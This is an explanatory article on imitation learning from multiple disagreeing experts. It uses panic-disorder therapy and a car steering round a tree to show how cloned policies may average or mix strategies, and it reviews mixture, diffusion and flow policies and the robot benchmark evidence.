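# Training on pooled expert demonstrations: a coherent method or an incoherent average?

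## What does it mean to imitate many experts at once?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of skilled people doing it. It suits tasks that people can do but struggle to describe fully. For example, an engineer who wants a robot arm to pick up tools can record a person steering the arm. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that the engineer then doesn't have to specify every movement.

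Expert demonstrations usually come from more than one person, and skilled people often do the same job in different ways. A system that imitates them all may learn a coherent method or a blend that none of them would endorse. Such a blend may or may not do the job worse, and finding out requires separate evidence.

A demonstration is a record of what an expert did, such as the motor commands in a robot task, the moves in a chess game or the transcript of a course of therapy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers write it as π(a | s), where s is the situation and a is the action. For a robot, s might be a camera image and a the next motor command. For a conversational language model, s is the text so far and a is the next piece of text.

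Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy. Software slides a window along each recording and pairs a short history of observations, s, with the action that came next, a. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure as standard in their paper *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*. Training then adjusts the policy to give high probability to the recorded actions, usually by minimising the average of −log π(a | s) over all the pairs. With unlimited data, this brings the policy's distribution over actions as close as possible to the experts' distribution, as Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*.

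Those pairs include no measure of success, so cloning alone cannot favour the expert whose method works better. They also usually have no label for the method the expert was following.

The missing label matters when the data contain two or more clearly different actions for the same situation. Researchers call such demonstrations multimodal because the distribution of actions has separate peaks, or modes (the word does not refer here to mixing text and images). The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a cup that one person grasps by the handle and another by the rim. In the formal definition that Datres and colleagues use, the experts' actions in a given situation fall into a finite number of sets, each a valid strategy, with a gap between any two. They attribute the gaps to differences in style, equally good choices, or something the expert responded to that the recording leaves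 out. The last cause could arise in therapy, where a therapist may change course because of a patient's facial expression but the transcript contains only the words.

### Psychotherapy as a test case

Much of the research on cloning concerns robots, whose demonstrators seldom belong to rival camps with their own theories, as therapists do. A school of psychotherapy is a group of practitioners who share a theory and its techniques. *Efficacy of psychotherapy in subthreshold depression patients* sorts the schools into five families. Psychodynamic therapies descend from Freud's psychoanalysis. Cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT) has patients recognise and challenge unhelpful beliefs and habits and try out alternatives. Humanistic therapies start from each person's own experience and needs. Systemic therapies, such as family therapy, look for the problem in the patient's circumstances. Interpersonal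 psychotherapy is a short, highly structured treatment that works on current relationships. On a finer count, Zarbo, Tasca and colleagues (2016) put the number of varieties at over 400 in *Integrative Psychotherapy Works*.

Schools of psychotherapy disagree in public. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank recalled a two-day workshop where proponents of six schools, from hypnosis to direct psychoanalysis, each gave a persuasive account of their own technique. When an audience member asked whether there was any kind of patient they could not treat, each replied, in effect, that their method worked with any patient psychotherapy could treat at all.

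Therapy is also well documented. Researchers tape sessions and have raters score what the therapist does, and *Measuring Verbal Psychotherapeutic Techniques* systematically reviews the many instruments for doing this. Outcomes are measured on standard scales. In *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a randomised trial with anxious patients, average scores on the Beck Anxiety Inventory fell by more than half under both treatments. Many other trials have also found that rival schools of therapy achieve similar results.

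In a survey of over 1,000 psychotherapists that Zarbo and colleagues cite, only 15% worked from a single theoretical orientation, and the median therapist drew on four. An archive of everyday therapy sessions would therefore already contain individual transcripts that mix orientations before anyone trained a model on it.

### Two therapists and one patient

People with panic disorder have sudden attacks of intense fear, often without an obvious trigger, and dread the next one. Suppose a patient with the disorder is midway through a therapy session when their heart starts to race and they feel dizzy.

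One therapist asks a patient with panic disorder to stay with the bodily sensations they fear. *Panic Disorder and Agoraphobia*, a treatment manual by Craske and Barlow (2014), explains this approach by treating the disorder as an acquired fear of those sensations. In a technique called interoceptive exposure, patients deliberately bring the sensations on by over-breathing or spinning, then endure them for at least 30 seconds to a minute after first noticing them. Patients who stop sooner may not learn that the sensations are harmless.

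Another therapist teaches slow breathing, on the theory that over-breathing causes or worsens the symptoms. One programme in the review *Breathwork Interventions for Adults with Clinically Diagnosed Anxiety Disorders* set weekly targets of 13, 11, 9 and finally 6 breaths a minute.

Both techniques come from within CBT, so they conflict less than, say, CBT and psychoanalysis do, but they still conflict. Breathing retraining was once central to treatments like Craske and Barlow's. Craske and Barlow have since given it a smaller role, and they warn that it "may even be countertherapeutic" if patients use it to avoid the sensations they are supposed to face.

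### Four things "averaging the experts" can mean

Suppose a developer clones a policy from the transcripts of many therapists, some of whom work one way and some the other. People who say that such a policy "averages" its experts may mean any of four things.

Action averaging means outputting a point between the experts' actions. Suppose the session has reached a breathing exercise. The exposure therapist would set 30 breaths a minute to bring the symptoms on, and the slow-breathing therapist would set 6. The midpoint, 18, is close to the normal adult rate, so it would neither provoke the symptoms nor soothe them. The same problem occurs in robotics when two demonstrators reach for an object from opposite sides and the average path runs between them. Training produces such averages when it penalises the squared distance from the recorded action. Words have no arithmetic midpoint, so the closest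 equivalent in conversation is a hedge, such as advice to notice the dizziness a little while breathing a little more slowly.

In a stepwise mixture, the policy chooses afresh at each step which expert to copy. Suppose π₁ is an exposure therapist and π₂ is a therapist who teaches patients to calm themselves by slowing their breathing. The policy's rule is then π(a | s) = w·π₁(a | s) + (1 − w)·π₂(a | s), where w is the weight on the exposure therapist. It might tell a patient that a racing heart is safe and worth staying with, then a minute later tell them to slow their breathing until their heart settles, and then ask what they learned from letting the feeling run. A competent therapist might make any one of these remarks, but if the draws are independent and the weights even, only one session in 512 would keep to a single method through ten turns. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports something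 similar in simulated driving, where a basic cloned policy could represent both a left and a right turn but could also be inconsistent when it drove through a complex city with no set route.

A whole-course mixture randomly picks one treatment for each patient at the start and keeps to it, so half the patients get exposure throughout and half get slow breathing throughout. A tally of opening moves over many patients would look the same as under the stepwise mixture, and an observer could tell the two apart only by following individual patients through treatment. For much the same reason, *Physical AI* recommends judging multimodal policies by success and consistency within each strategy rather than by average error.

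Majority choice means always taking the action that the pooled experts take most often. Language models come close to this at low temperature, a setting that concentrates the output on the most likely continuation. If the experts in 60 of 100 transcripts respond to a racing heart with slow breathing, every patient with a racing heart gets slow breathing and none gets the other method.

A policy that always gives the most common reply may still switch methods, because the most common reply is determined separately for each situation. The patient might return a week later and mention having run upstairs on purpose to make their heart pound. If such a report occurs in 30 of the exposure transcripts and 5 of the breathing ones, the most common reply is now the exposure therapist's, and the policy changes method without any random draw.

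### Three tests of coherence

"Coherent" can be just as slippery as "average", so it helps to break it into three tests.

An action passes the action test if some expert would take it in the same situation. Action averaging usually fails this test because the mean of several separated strategies typically belongs to none of them. The other three blends pass if the policy has learned its experts accurately, because they only output actions that some expert would take.

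To pass the plan test, the actions taken together must fit one plan. A whole-course mixture passes if the experts had plans. A stepwise mixture generally fails, and majority choice passes only while the same camp stays in the majority from one situation to the next.

A therapist can follow one plan while using several techniques. The 16-session protocol in *Efficacy of a specific model for cognitive-behavioral therapy among panic disorder patients* teaches slow breathing in session two, then has patients breathe deeply for 90 seconds in session three to bring on the symptoms that slow breathing is meant to calm. The two exercises fit together because the therapist also explains how over-breathing produces the symptoms. Craske and Barlow keep slow breathing for patients whose breathing is visibly irregular, provided that it does not become a way of avoiding the sensations. Both treatments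 have a reason for using each technique when they do. A stepwise mixture could produce the same sequence by chance, and a reader with one transcript might never know. Several runs with similar patients would be needed to show that the switches follow no rule.

The rationale test checks whether the explanation a patient receives fits what the patient then does. It applies only to policies that explain themselves, which most robot policies don't. It should be kept separate from the plan test because a policy can copy its explanations from one expert and its exercises from another. For example, a patient might hear that a pounding heart is harmless and then spend every session practising how to slow it down. The exercises would form a good plan on their own, but they don't fit the explanation.

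### Why failing a test need not harm the patient

All three tests describe behaviour. Recovery is a separate measurement, and the link between the two is looser than one might expect.

An action that fails the action test, because no expert would take it, can still work. If one demonstrator pushes a box slightly left of centre and another slightly right, the average push lands in the middle and moves the box straight ahead. Datres and colleagues acknowledge such cases but attribute them to a lucky fit with the task and would not call them faithful imitation.

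The panic literature offers some direct evidence on the plan test. Pompoli, Furukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder*, pooled 72 randomised studies with 4,064 participants to estimate what each component of treatment contributes. They also checked whether breathing retraining undermines exposure when a treatment includes both. They found no significant interaction, but they warn that their data were sparse and had little power to detect one, so the result cannot rule out a conflict. In a small experiment, *Diaphragmatic breathing during virtual reality exposure therapy for aviophobia*, Shiban, Diemer and colleagues (2017) put 29 people with a fear of flying through simulated flights, about half of them while breathing at six breaths a minute. The breathing did not interfere with the exposure, and that group's fear of flying tended to fall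 further, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. However, these patients feared flying, and slow breathing could interfere more with exposure for people who fear a racing heart, because it calms the sensation they fear.

Mixing methods can still make treatment less effective by leaving less time for what works. In *Maximizing the efficacy of interoceptive exposure by optimizing inhibitory learning* (2013), 120 people with a marked fear of anxiety symptoms each had a single session. Intensive exposure reduced that fear more than the low dose common in treatment manuals. It also reduced fear more than a low dose without the controlled breathing and long rests, which suggests that too little exposure did more harm than the breathing did. The groups did not differ in how well they kept their gains. Pompoli and colleagues suggest that the weaker packages in their data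 did worse for a similar reason, because hours are limited and less effective components take time from better ones. This could weaken a blend even if its parts don't contradict each other, and it could weaken a coherent treatment too. The best and worst combinations in their analysis could both pass as CBT, yet the odds of remission differed between them by a factor of about 7.7 (with a wide credible interval, from 1.75 to 33).

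A treatment can apparently work even if its rationale is wrong. The trial *Opposing breathing therapies for panic disorder* (2012) drew on two theories of panic with opposite implications. It trained one group of patients to raise the carbon dioxide in their breath and another to lower it, and both groups learned to do this. Both improved, by 1.34 and 1.53 on a standardised scale where 0.8 counts as large, and they held their gains at six months. The change in carbon dioxide is therefore very unlikely to have caused the improvement.

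That result concerns false rationales, though, and each group's exercises did agree with a theory. A rationale that clashes with the exercises may have a different effect. According to an interview in The Carlat Report's *Psychotherapy, Pharmacotherapy and the Common Ingredients of Healing*, the theory behind a treatment need not be true, but both patient and therapist must find it plausible. *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar model by the psychologist Bruce Wampold, in which a believable explanation of the patient's distress helps by raising the expectation of getting better. If that is right, a mismatch between what the therapist says and the exercises would do harm mainly when the patient notices it.

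## When does a cloned policy average the actions themselves?

Whether a cloned policy averages its experts' actions depends on how training scores errors and what shapes of distribution the policy can express. The developer chooses both, so the same demonstrations can produce an average under one design and a faithful copy under another.

### Squared error returns the mean

Suppose a policy outputs a single number f(s), such as a steering angle, and training minimises the average squared difference between f(s) and the expert's action a. Let m(s) be the mean of the experts' actions in situation s. The difference f(s) − a equals (f(s) − m(s)) + (m(s) − a). Squaring this and averaging over the experts' actions gives

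E[(f(s) − a)² | s] = (f(s) − m(s))² + Var(a | s)

because the cross term contains the average of m(s) − a, which is zero. The variance measures how much the experts disagree, and no choice of f can change it. The error is therefore smallest when f(s) = m(s). Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, set out this result for neural networks and warned that the average of several correct answers may itself be wrong. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to output any value in any situation.

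Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, illustrate the danger with a tree that experts pass on the left or the right equally often. Suppose half the drivers steer 30 degrees left (−30) and half 30 degrees right (+30). A policy that outputs f has an average squared error of

½(f + 30)² + ½(f − 30)² = f² + 900

The minimum is at f = 0, which steers straight into the tree. A policy that copied the right-hand drivers perfectly would have a loss of 1,800, twice that of the policy that crashes. More demonstrations would only make the estimate of 0 more precise. If 70% of the drivers went right, the output would be 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30 = 12 degrees right, which might still hit the tree. A larger network doesn't help either. Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) draw the general distinction between an expressive network and an expressive distribution.

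Penalising the absolute difference instead of its square trains the policy to output the median action. With an even split, every angle from −30 to 30 degrees has the same average error of 30 degrees, so the loss doesn't rule out steering into the tree. With a 70:30 split in favour of going right, the median is 30 degrees right, and the policy makes the majority choice.

The formula holds only imperfectly in practice. In *Behavior Transformers* (Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues, 2022), a squared-error policy trained on 200 demonstrations of a point moving left or right around a block learned to output zero. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared policies on real roads, including three stretches where a side road branched off. The policy that output a single steering angle swerved towards the side road on 89% of passes, against 44% for one that chose among discrete angles.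 Each rate is based on only nine passes, so the gap is suggestive at best. According to *Diffusion-2BC*, a real network may also settle on one of the modes instead of their mean.

### A single Gaussian peaks at the tree

A policy can output a distribution instead of one angle. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with centre μ and width σ. With a fixed width, −log π(a | s) equals (a − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant, so maximising likelihood is the same as minimising squared error, and the centre again points at the tree.

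If training also fits the width, the best σ² is the remaining mean squared error, here 900, so σ is 30 degrees. The policy's probability density is highest straight ahead, where no expert drove. If the tree blocks everything within 15 degrees of straight ahead, 38% of the angles sampled from the policy hit it. Only 16% are within 5 degrees of an angle that an expert chose.

A different single-peaked distribution would do no better. *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities* (2025) gave its ordinary cloned policy a Beta distribution for each control, which keeps steering within its physical range. A Beta distribution can have at most one peak inside that range, so it cannot peak at both 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right.

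Ke and colleagues explain why training accepts such a poor fit. Cloning minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(a | s) log [p(a | s) / π(a | s)]

where p is the experts' distribution and the sum runs over actions. The sum becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to something the experts did, but it has no direct charge for actions they never took. A Gaussian that has to cover both swerves therefore covers the tree as well.

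Swapping the two distributions to get KL(π ‖ p) puts the heavy penalty on actions the experts would not take. The best narrow Gaussian then covers only one side of the tree, which Ke and colleagues consider good enough for many tasks. This version is harder to train because demonstrations show what the experts did but don't directly give the probability that an expert would take an action the policy proposes. Ke and colleagues estimate the missing quantity with a second network that learns to tell expert behaviour from the policy's, or by asking an expert during training.

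### A classifier averages probabilities instead

A policy can instead choose among three steering options: 30 degrees left, straight ahead and 30 degrees right. Each expert action is then recorded as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so left is (1, 0, 0) and right is (0, 0, 1). Bishop shows that training on such targets still returns their mean, but here the mean is (½, 0, ½), which is how often the experts chose each option. Straight ahead gets no probability, so a policy that samples from these probabilities will steer left or right.

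The protection holds only if the policy picks one option. If the software instead multiplied each angle by its probability and added up the results, it would steer into the tree again.

Even when actions are discrete, a policy that is too inflexible to match the experts can learn to choose an action they never take. In a small example by Ke and colleagues, the experts choose actions a and b equally often and never choose c. The learner can adopt only three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that picks a and b with probability ε each and c the rest of the time. If ε is 0.1, the mixture picks c 80% of the time. Cloning still selects the mixture because its KL divergence is log 5, or about 1.6, while each pure policy has infinite divergence because it gives zero probability to an action the experts take half the time.

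Another difficulty is that B options for each of d controls give B^d combinations, which soon becomes too many as d grows. Choosing each control separately avoids this but, as *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) notes, can produce uncoordinated behaviour. Suppose half the drivers brake hard and stay in lane, while the other half keep their speed and swerve. A policy that sampled speed and steering independently would keep its speed and stay in lane a quarter of the time, and the car would hit the tree.

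### Policies built to keep the modes apart

Researchers had devised several remedies for continuous actions well before 2025. Bishop's mixture density network, from 1994, replaces the single Gaussian with a weighted sum of them:

π(a | s) = Σᵢ αᵢ(s) · N(a; μᵢ(s), σᵢ(s)²)

For each situation, a mixture density network outputs a weight αᵢ, a centre μᵢ and a width σᵢ for every component, and the weights sum to 1. Training minimises the negative log of the probability density that the weighted sum of components assigns to the expert's action. Two components are enough for the tree example, centred on −30 and 30 with weights of ½. To act, the policy picks a component according to the weights and draws an angle from it. A mixture density network had the lowest swerve rate in the real-road test, 33%, but over nine passes that is equivalent to only one swerve fewer than the classifier.

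Behavior Transformers combine a classifier with a correction. The method first uses k-means, a clustering algorithm, to find k centres among the recorded actions, then rewrites each action as the nearest centre plus an offset. If the centres are −30 and 30 degrees, a swerve of 27 degrees right becomes centre 30 with an offset of −3. A transformer network takes the last few observations and outputs a probability and a proposed offset for every centre. The policy draws a centre according to these probabilities and adds its offset.

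The offsets could reintroduce averaging because they are trained with squared error. If every example trained every offset, the offset for centre −30 would have a target of 0 when the expert went left and 60 when the expert went right. The mean target would be 30, and adding that to −30 gives 0, where the tree is. Shafiullah and colleagues prevent this by training only the offset of the centre nearest to the expert's action. Actions within a cluster can still be averaged. *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024), which replaced k-means with learned codes, points out that too few clusters merge several modes and too many split a single mode.

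The energy-based policies of *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) score actions instead of producing them. The network takes a situation and a candidate action and outputs an energy E(s, a). Lower energy means higher probability, according to a formula that *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) sets out:

π(a | s) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = ∫ exp(−E(s, a)) da

To act, the policy searches for the action with the lowest energy. In the tree example, E has minima at −30 and 30. A slight change in the car's position can change which minimum is lower, so the chosen angle jumps from one side of the tree to the other even though E changes smoothly. The policy has to repeat this search at every step, and training can only approximate the integral over all possible actions that it requires. On real roads, the basic energy-based policy had the same swerve rate as the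 classifier and drove no better overall. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* suggests that road following offers too few real choices for the method to show an advantage.

A latent-variable policy adds a hidden code z for whatever the situation leaves open. During training, an encoder q(z | a, s) turns the expert's action into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the action from z and s. If z indicates that the driver went left, the mean of the remaining possibilities is −30 and averaging does no harm. When the policy runs, it has no expert action to encode, so it draws z from a prior distribution p(z | s). Training has to keep the codes close to that prior, and it minimises

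reconstruction error + β · D(q, p)

where D measures the distance between the codes and the prior, and β sets how much it counts. ACT, a widely used robot policy from 2023, is of this kind.

Diffusion and flow matching have since become the dominant approach. Both start from random noise and turn it into an action in steps. To train a diffusion policy, software takes an expert action a₀ and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

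aₜ = √ᾱₜ · a₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

As t rises, ᾱₜ falls and noise makes up more of the noisy action. The network receives the noisy action, the step t and the situation, and learns to predict ε. The policy chooses an action by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing the noise that the network predicts. Flow matching draws a straight line from a noise value u to the expert action a, with points x(r) = (1 − r)u + ra for r between 0 and 1. The network learns the velocity along the line, a − u, and the policy follows the learned velocities from a random starting point.

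Both methods train on squared error, so they average too, as Jia, An and colleagues explain in *MARS Policy* (2026). The network learns the mean velocity at each point, and the random start separates the modes. In the tree example, rescaled so that the two swerves are −1 and +1, the noise at r = 0 contains no information about which way the expert went, so the average destination is 0, the tree. But a point that starts right of centre stays there. As r grows, the training lines that pass through its position come increasingly from demonstrations that swerve right, and the average destination moves to +1. A point that starts left of centre ends up on the left in the same way.

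*Diffusion-2BC* tests this directly with a task in which the policy receives an image of scattered toy shapes and has to pick a point inside any one of them. The squared-error policy missed the nearest shape by 4.02 on average, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary diffusion policy.

Starting from random noise makes training and running the policy slower, and most phases of a task have only one sensible way forward. Jia and colleagues therefore start from a blend of noise and the robot's recent movements, with a learned weight that adds noise where the demonstrations diverge. In real-robot tests, this cut the time to compute an action by 83% compared with standard flow matching.

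### Limits on the number of modes

A policy that can represent several modes may still lose them in training. Datres and colleagues derive limits for latent-variable policies and for policies that map noise to actions.

For latent-variable policies, the question is how much the code reveals. Let M be the mode that the expert's action belongs to, K the number of modes, and ρ the probability that the reconstructed action falls outside M. The mutual information I(A; Z | S) measures how much the code reveals about the action beyond what the situation already does. If the decoder does no worse than random guessing among the modes, then on average over situations

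I(A; Z | S) ≥ H(M | S) − [H_b(ρ) + ρ log(K − 1)]

Here H(M | S) is the uncertainty about the mode once the situation is known, and H_b(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). The code must carry enough information to identify the mode, minus an allowance for accepted errors. Perfect recovery of K equally common modes takes log K, which is one bit for the two ways around the tree and four bits for 16 routes. With a 10% error rate, the code for the tree example still needs about 0.53 bits.

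Strong regularisation removes this information. When D is the usual penalty, which measures the KL divergence from the prior separately for each action's code, the optimal policy satisfies

I(A; Z | S) ≤ C/β

where C is the loss of a policy that ignores z. Such a policy pays no penalty, so its loss is C whatever the value of β. The optimal policy must do at least as well, which means that β times its penalty is at most C. The penalty is in turn at least as large as the information in the code, so doubling β halves the most that the code can carry.

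For the rescaled tree, with absolute error as the reconstruction loss, C is 1. To recover the expert's side perfectly, the code must carry log 2, or about 0.69 nats, which is possible only if β is at most about 1.4. At β = 10, the code carries at most 0.1 nats. By the earlier inequality, the decoder must then get the expert's side wrong at least 28% of the time, even though the encoder received the answer.

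Datres and colleagues conclude that ACT's default of β = 10 is likely to produce policies with a single mode, although the threshold in a real system depends on how the loss is scaled. ACT also sets z to the mean of its prior when it runs, so it would produce one output per situation even if the latent code did keep the modes apart. Lowering β below the threshold does not guarantee that a policy recovers the modes. In the navigation tests, every run above the calculated threshold failed to recover them accurately enough, and so did several runs below it.

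A different penalty avoids this conflict by comparing the prior only with the codes pooled across all actions:

q(z | s) = Σₖ p(M = k | s) · qₖ(z | s)

where qₖ is the distribution of codes for mode k. Suppose left and right swerves occupy separate regions of the code space, and the prior covers both in the right proportions. The penalty is then zero while the code still identifies the mode completely, so I(M; Z | S = s) = H(M | S = s). A good match on the pooled codes doesn't ensure that every draw from the prior decodes to a valid action, though, so the policy may still produce bad ones when it runs.

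Diffusion and flow policies have no such code, and their limit is geometric. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the map from starting noise to action, meaning the most by which the map can stretch the distance between two noise values. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two modes and N the number of modes that each receive a probability above τ. Then

N ≤ 1 + ⌊ [2(√(2π) · |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) · τ)] · L/Δ ⌋

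where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In words, a smooth map cannot give appreciable probability to many widely separated modes. The bound is loose. At τ = 0.01 the factor in front of L/Δ is about 545, so it permits 16 modes once L/Δ exceeds roughly 0.03.

A related result bears more directly on averaging. Let B be the probability that the policy's action falls outside every mode. Then

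L · B ≥ (N − 1) · (Δ/2) · φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))

where φ is the normal density. To reach several modes, the map must either change sharply between them or sometimes produce invalid "bridge" actions. For the tree, take a simple map that multiplies the noise by L and cuts off the result at −30 and 30. Noise between −30/L and 30/L gives an angle between the two swerves. This happens in 68% of draws when L is 30, 8% when L is 300 and 0.8% when L is 3,000, and no finite L brings it to zero. Techniques that stabilise training by keeping the network smooth can therefore make the problem worse.

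Datres and colleagues measured this trade-off in a flow policy on four navigation tasks. In the tasks with two and four possible routes, L/Δ was about 7.9 and 17.7, and the policy produced almost no invalid bridges. In the two tasks with 16 routes, L/Δ was only 2.6 and 1.7, and invalid paths made up 46% and 55% of the transitions between modes. Yet the policy reached all 16 routes in one of these tasks and 15 in the other, so it could copy nearly every expert and still produce averages. Four tasks are too few to separate the effect of smoothness from that of the number of routes.

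These results concern what a policy can represent, and a trained policy may not reach that limit. They matter only where experts respond differently to the same situation, which Datres and colleagues found to be rare in standard robot benchmarks.

### What carries over to language

A language model is a classifier because it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Bishop's result for classifiers therefore implies that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the model's probabilities match how often the therapists in the data continued the text with each token.

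In the earlier breathing exercise, a policy with a numerical output and a squared-error loss would output the midpoint, 18 breaths a minute. A language model that had learned to imitate the two therapists accurately would write 30 half the time and 6 the other half, and almost never 18.

The coordination problem carries over to language models because a reply contains many tokens. If the demonstrated answers were "30" and "06" and a model chose each digit separately, it could write "36" or "00". Language models avoid this by choosing tokens in order, each conditional on the ones before, so a 3 makes the following 0 likely. This does not show that the same mechanism keeps a whole course of therapy to one method.

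The lopsided penalty in cloning also applies to language models. Training heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to a reply that an expert gave, but it penalizes invented replies only indirectly, through the probability they take from real ones. A model that could not fit its therapists exactly might therefore give some probability to replies that none of them would give, including a hedge between exposure and slow breathing. Ke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in toy problems, not in text, so how often it happens in language models is an open question.

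When a policy outputs tokens, software can choose between two equally likely ones by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, then outputting one token if the number is below 0.5 and the other if it is above. The sampling step makes the sharp jump that a flow policy has to learn, and no output lies between the two tokens, so the limit on smooth maps does not apply in the same form.

The information requirement is more general because it assumes only that the modes are distinct. Any system that selects a therapist's method through a code needs a code that distinguishes the methods. An ordinary language model has no separate code. Once it has sampled the opening of a reply, the only record of which therapist it is following is the text itself.

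## Do robots perform worse when their demonstrators disagree?

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, found little support on 28 standard benchmarks for the reason many roboticists gave for diffusion and flow policies having overtaken regression policies. The explanation was that regression policies, which output a single action and train on squared error, average conflicting actions and so perform badly on tasks that people do in several ways.

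### Regression nearly matches flow on standard benchmarks

Earlier comparisons had often also given the newer kinds of policy better networks. Pan and colleagues removed this advantage by taking three network designs popular for diffusion policies and training each as both a newer kind of policy and a regression policy. For the regression version, they fixed the network's noise input at zero and had it predict the action in a single step. For LIBERO, a collection of 130 tasks with instructions in everyday language, they fine-tuned the same large pretrained robot model as a flow policy and as a regression policy.

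Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, all of which required high precision, such as the exact insertion in Tool-Hang. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, a long-standing example of a task with several modes, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and can go round it on either side. On the hardest of four LIBERO test sets, flow succeeded in 81.6% of trials and regression in 78.0%. On another, regression succeeded in 97.2% and flow in 95.8%. The choice of network affected performance much more than the choice between regression and flow.

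Pan and colleagues then ran three tests of whether the flow policies had learned separate modes. In the first, they sampled many actions from the policies in situations where demonstrators were likely to disagree. These included a Push-T position from which both routes are equally good, and the moment before insertion in Tool-Hang, where the human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. The sampled actions formed a single cluster in each situation, and in Push-T they all went round the same side.

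The second test replaced the policy's random draw with the mean of 64 draws. If a policy had learned to pass a tree on either side, averaging its draws would steer it into the tree. The success rate fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 on a kitchen task, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang.

For the third test, Pan and colleagues removed disagreement from the data. They recorded a trained flow policy performing the task with its noise fixed at zero, so that it always responded to the same situation in the same way, and trained new policies on the recordings. Flow had beaten regression by 0.78 to 0.58 with the original human demonstrations, and it still won by 0.72 to 0.64 with the recordings, so handling disagreement among demonstrators cannot be its only advantage. The gap did shrink from 20 points to 8, although Pan and colleagues call the narrowing slight. Human variation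 may therefore explain part of flow's original lead, but the gap may also have shrunk because one network's behaviour is easier for another network to copy.

They attribute the rest to combining noise during training with prediction in several steps, each with its own target. To test this, they built a policy with only two steps. The first step predicts the action from the situation. The second predicts it again, using a slightly noisy copy of the correct action during training and the first step's prediction when the policy runs. Both steps are trained with squared error and the policy runs without randomness, so it cannot represent two modes in one situation. It still matched flow, scoring 82.2% on the hardest LIBERO set. Adding only the noise gave no improvement over regression, and adding only the second step made performance worse.

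### Few benchmark situations contain a real conflict

Datres and colleagues examined the demonstrations themselves. They grouped closely similar recorded situations, sorted the actions that followed into clusters, and counted the clusters. They checked this method on artificial navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 known routes and got counts of 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. They then applied it to five standard benchmarks and to their own task, in which a surgical robot grasps tissue in either of two ways.

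| Demonstrations | Modes over the next 10 actions | Modes over the next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.014 | 1.027 |
| Meta-World | 1.037 | 1.067 |
| Push-T | 1.068 | 1.005 |
| BlockPush | 1.136 | 1.164 |
| Kitchen | 1.143 | 1.231 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.468 | 2.267 |

Researchers had used most of these benchmarks to evaluate policies designed to handle several modes, but the average situation in them has barely more than one mode. Regression was again competitive on these benchmarks.

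But an average can hide a few important choices. If one situation in 20 offered four routes and the others offered one, the average would be 1.15, which is close to the figures for BlockPush and Kitchen. Jia and colleagues argue that robot tasks often follow this pattern. Pan and colleagues did look at situations where a choice was likely, but they sampled from trained policies, which can miss choices present in the demonstrations.

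### Why a policy learns one action per situation

The demonstrators in Kitchen did their jobs in different orders. Over 1,000 runs, the orders varied about as much with regression policies as with flow policies. A regression policy always gives the same output for the same input, so this variety must come from differences in what the robot observes.

Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. A robot's observations have many dimensions, so the same one rarely recurs, and two similar observations rarely come with conflicting actions. A network can then fit every demonstration by switching sharply between actions when the observation changes a little. Suppose one driver passed the tree on the left when the road was in shade, and another passed it on the right when the road was in sunlight. A network could learn to go left in shade and right in sunlight. It would avoid the tree in both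 cases, but its choice of side would depend on the lighting, which had nothing to do with either driver's choice.

In November 2026, Chew Chia and colleagues traced the problem to how developers build the datasets. A recording contains what the demonstrator did at each moment but not the other things they might equally well have done, so a diffusion policy with enough capacity and training memorises the one action paired with each observation.

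They measure the consequence with the Wasserstein distance W, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. At a given observation, let E be the demonstrator's distribution over actions, D the distribution of the k actions recorded there, and π the trained policy's distribution. The triangle inequality gives

|W(π, E) − W(D, E)| ≤ W(π, D)

If the policy has memorised its data, the right-hand side is small, so the policy is about as far from the demonstrator as the recorded actions are. A single recorded action poorly represents a demonstrator who uses four methods equally often.

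They propose returning to the same state and asking the demonstrator for an action k times. If four methods are equally common, ten queries reveal 3.8 of them on average. In an artificial task with four valid ranges of action, they kept the dataset at 1,000 pairs and set k to 1, 10 or 100. At k = 1, all of the policy's valid actions for a given observation fell in one range, and drawing 100 actions instead of 10 found hardly any more ranges. At k = 100, the valid actions were spread evenly over all four. The share of invalid actions was similar in each case. With 100,000 pairs, the policy trained at k = 1 caught up, because it could learn from neighbouring observations. Repeated queries therefore help only when data are sparse, but typical robot datasets are sparse in this sense.

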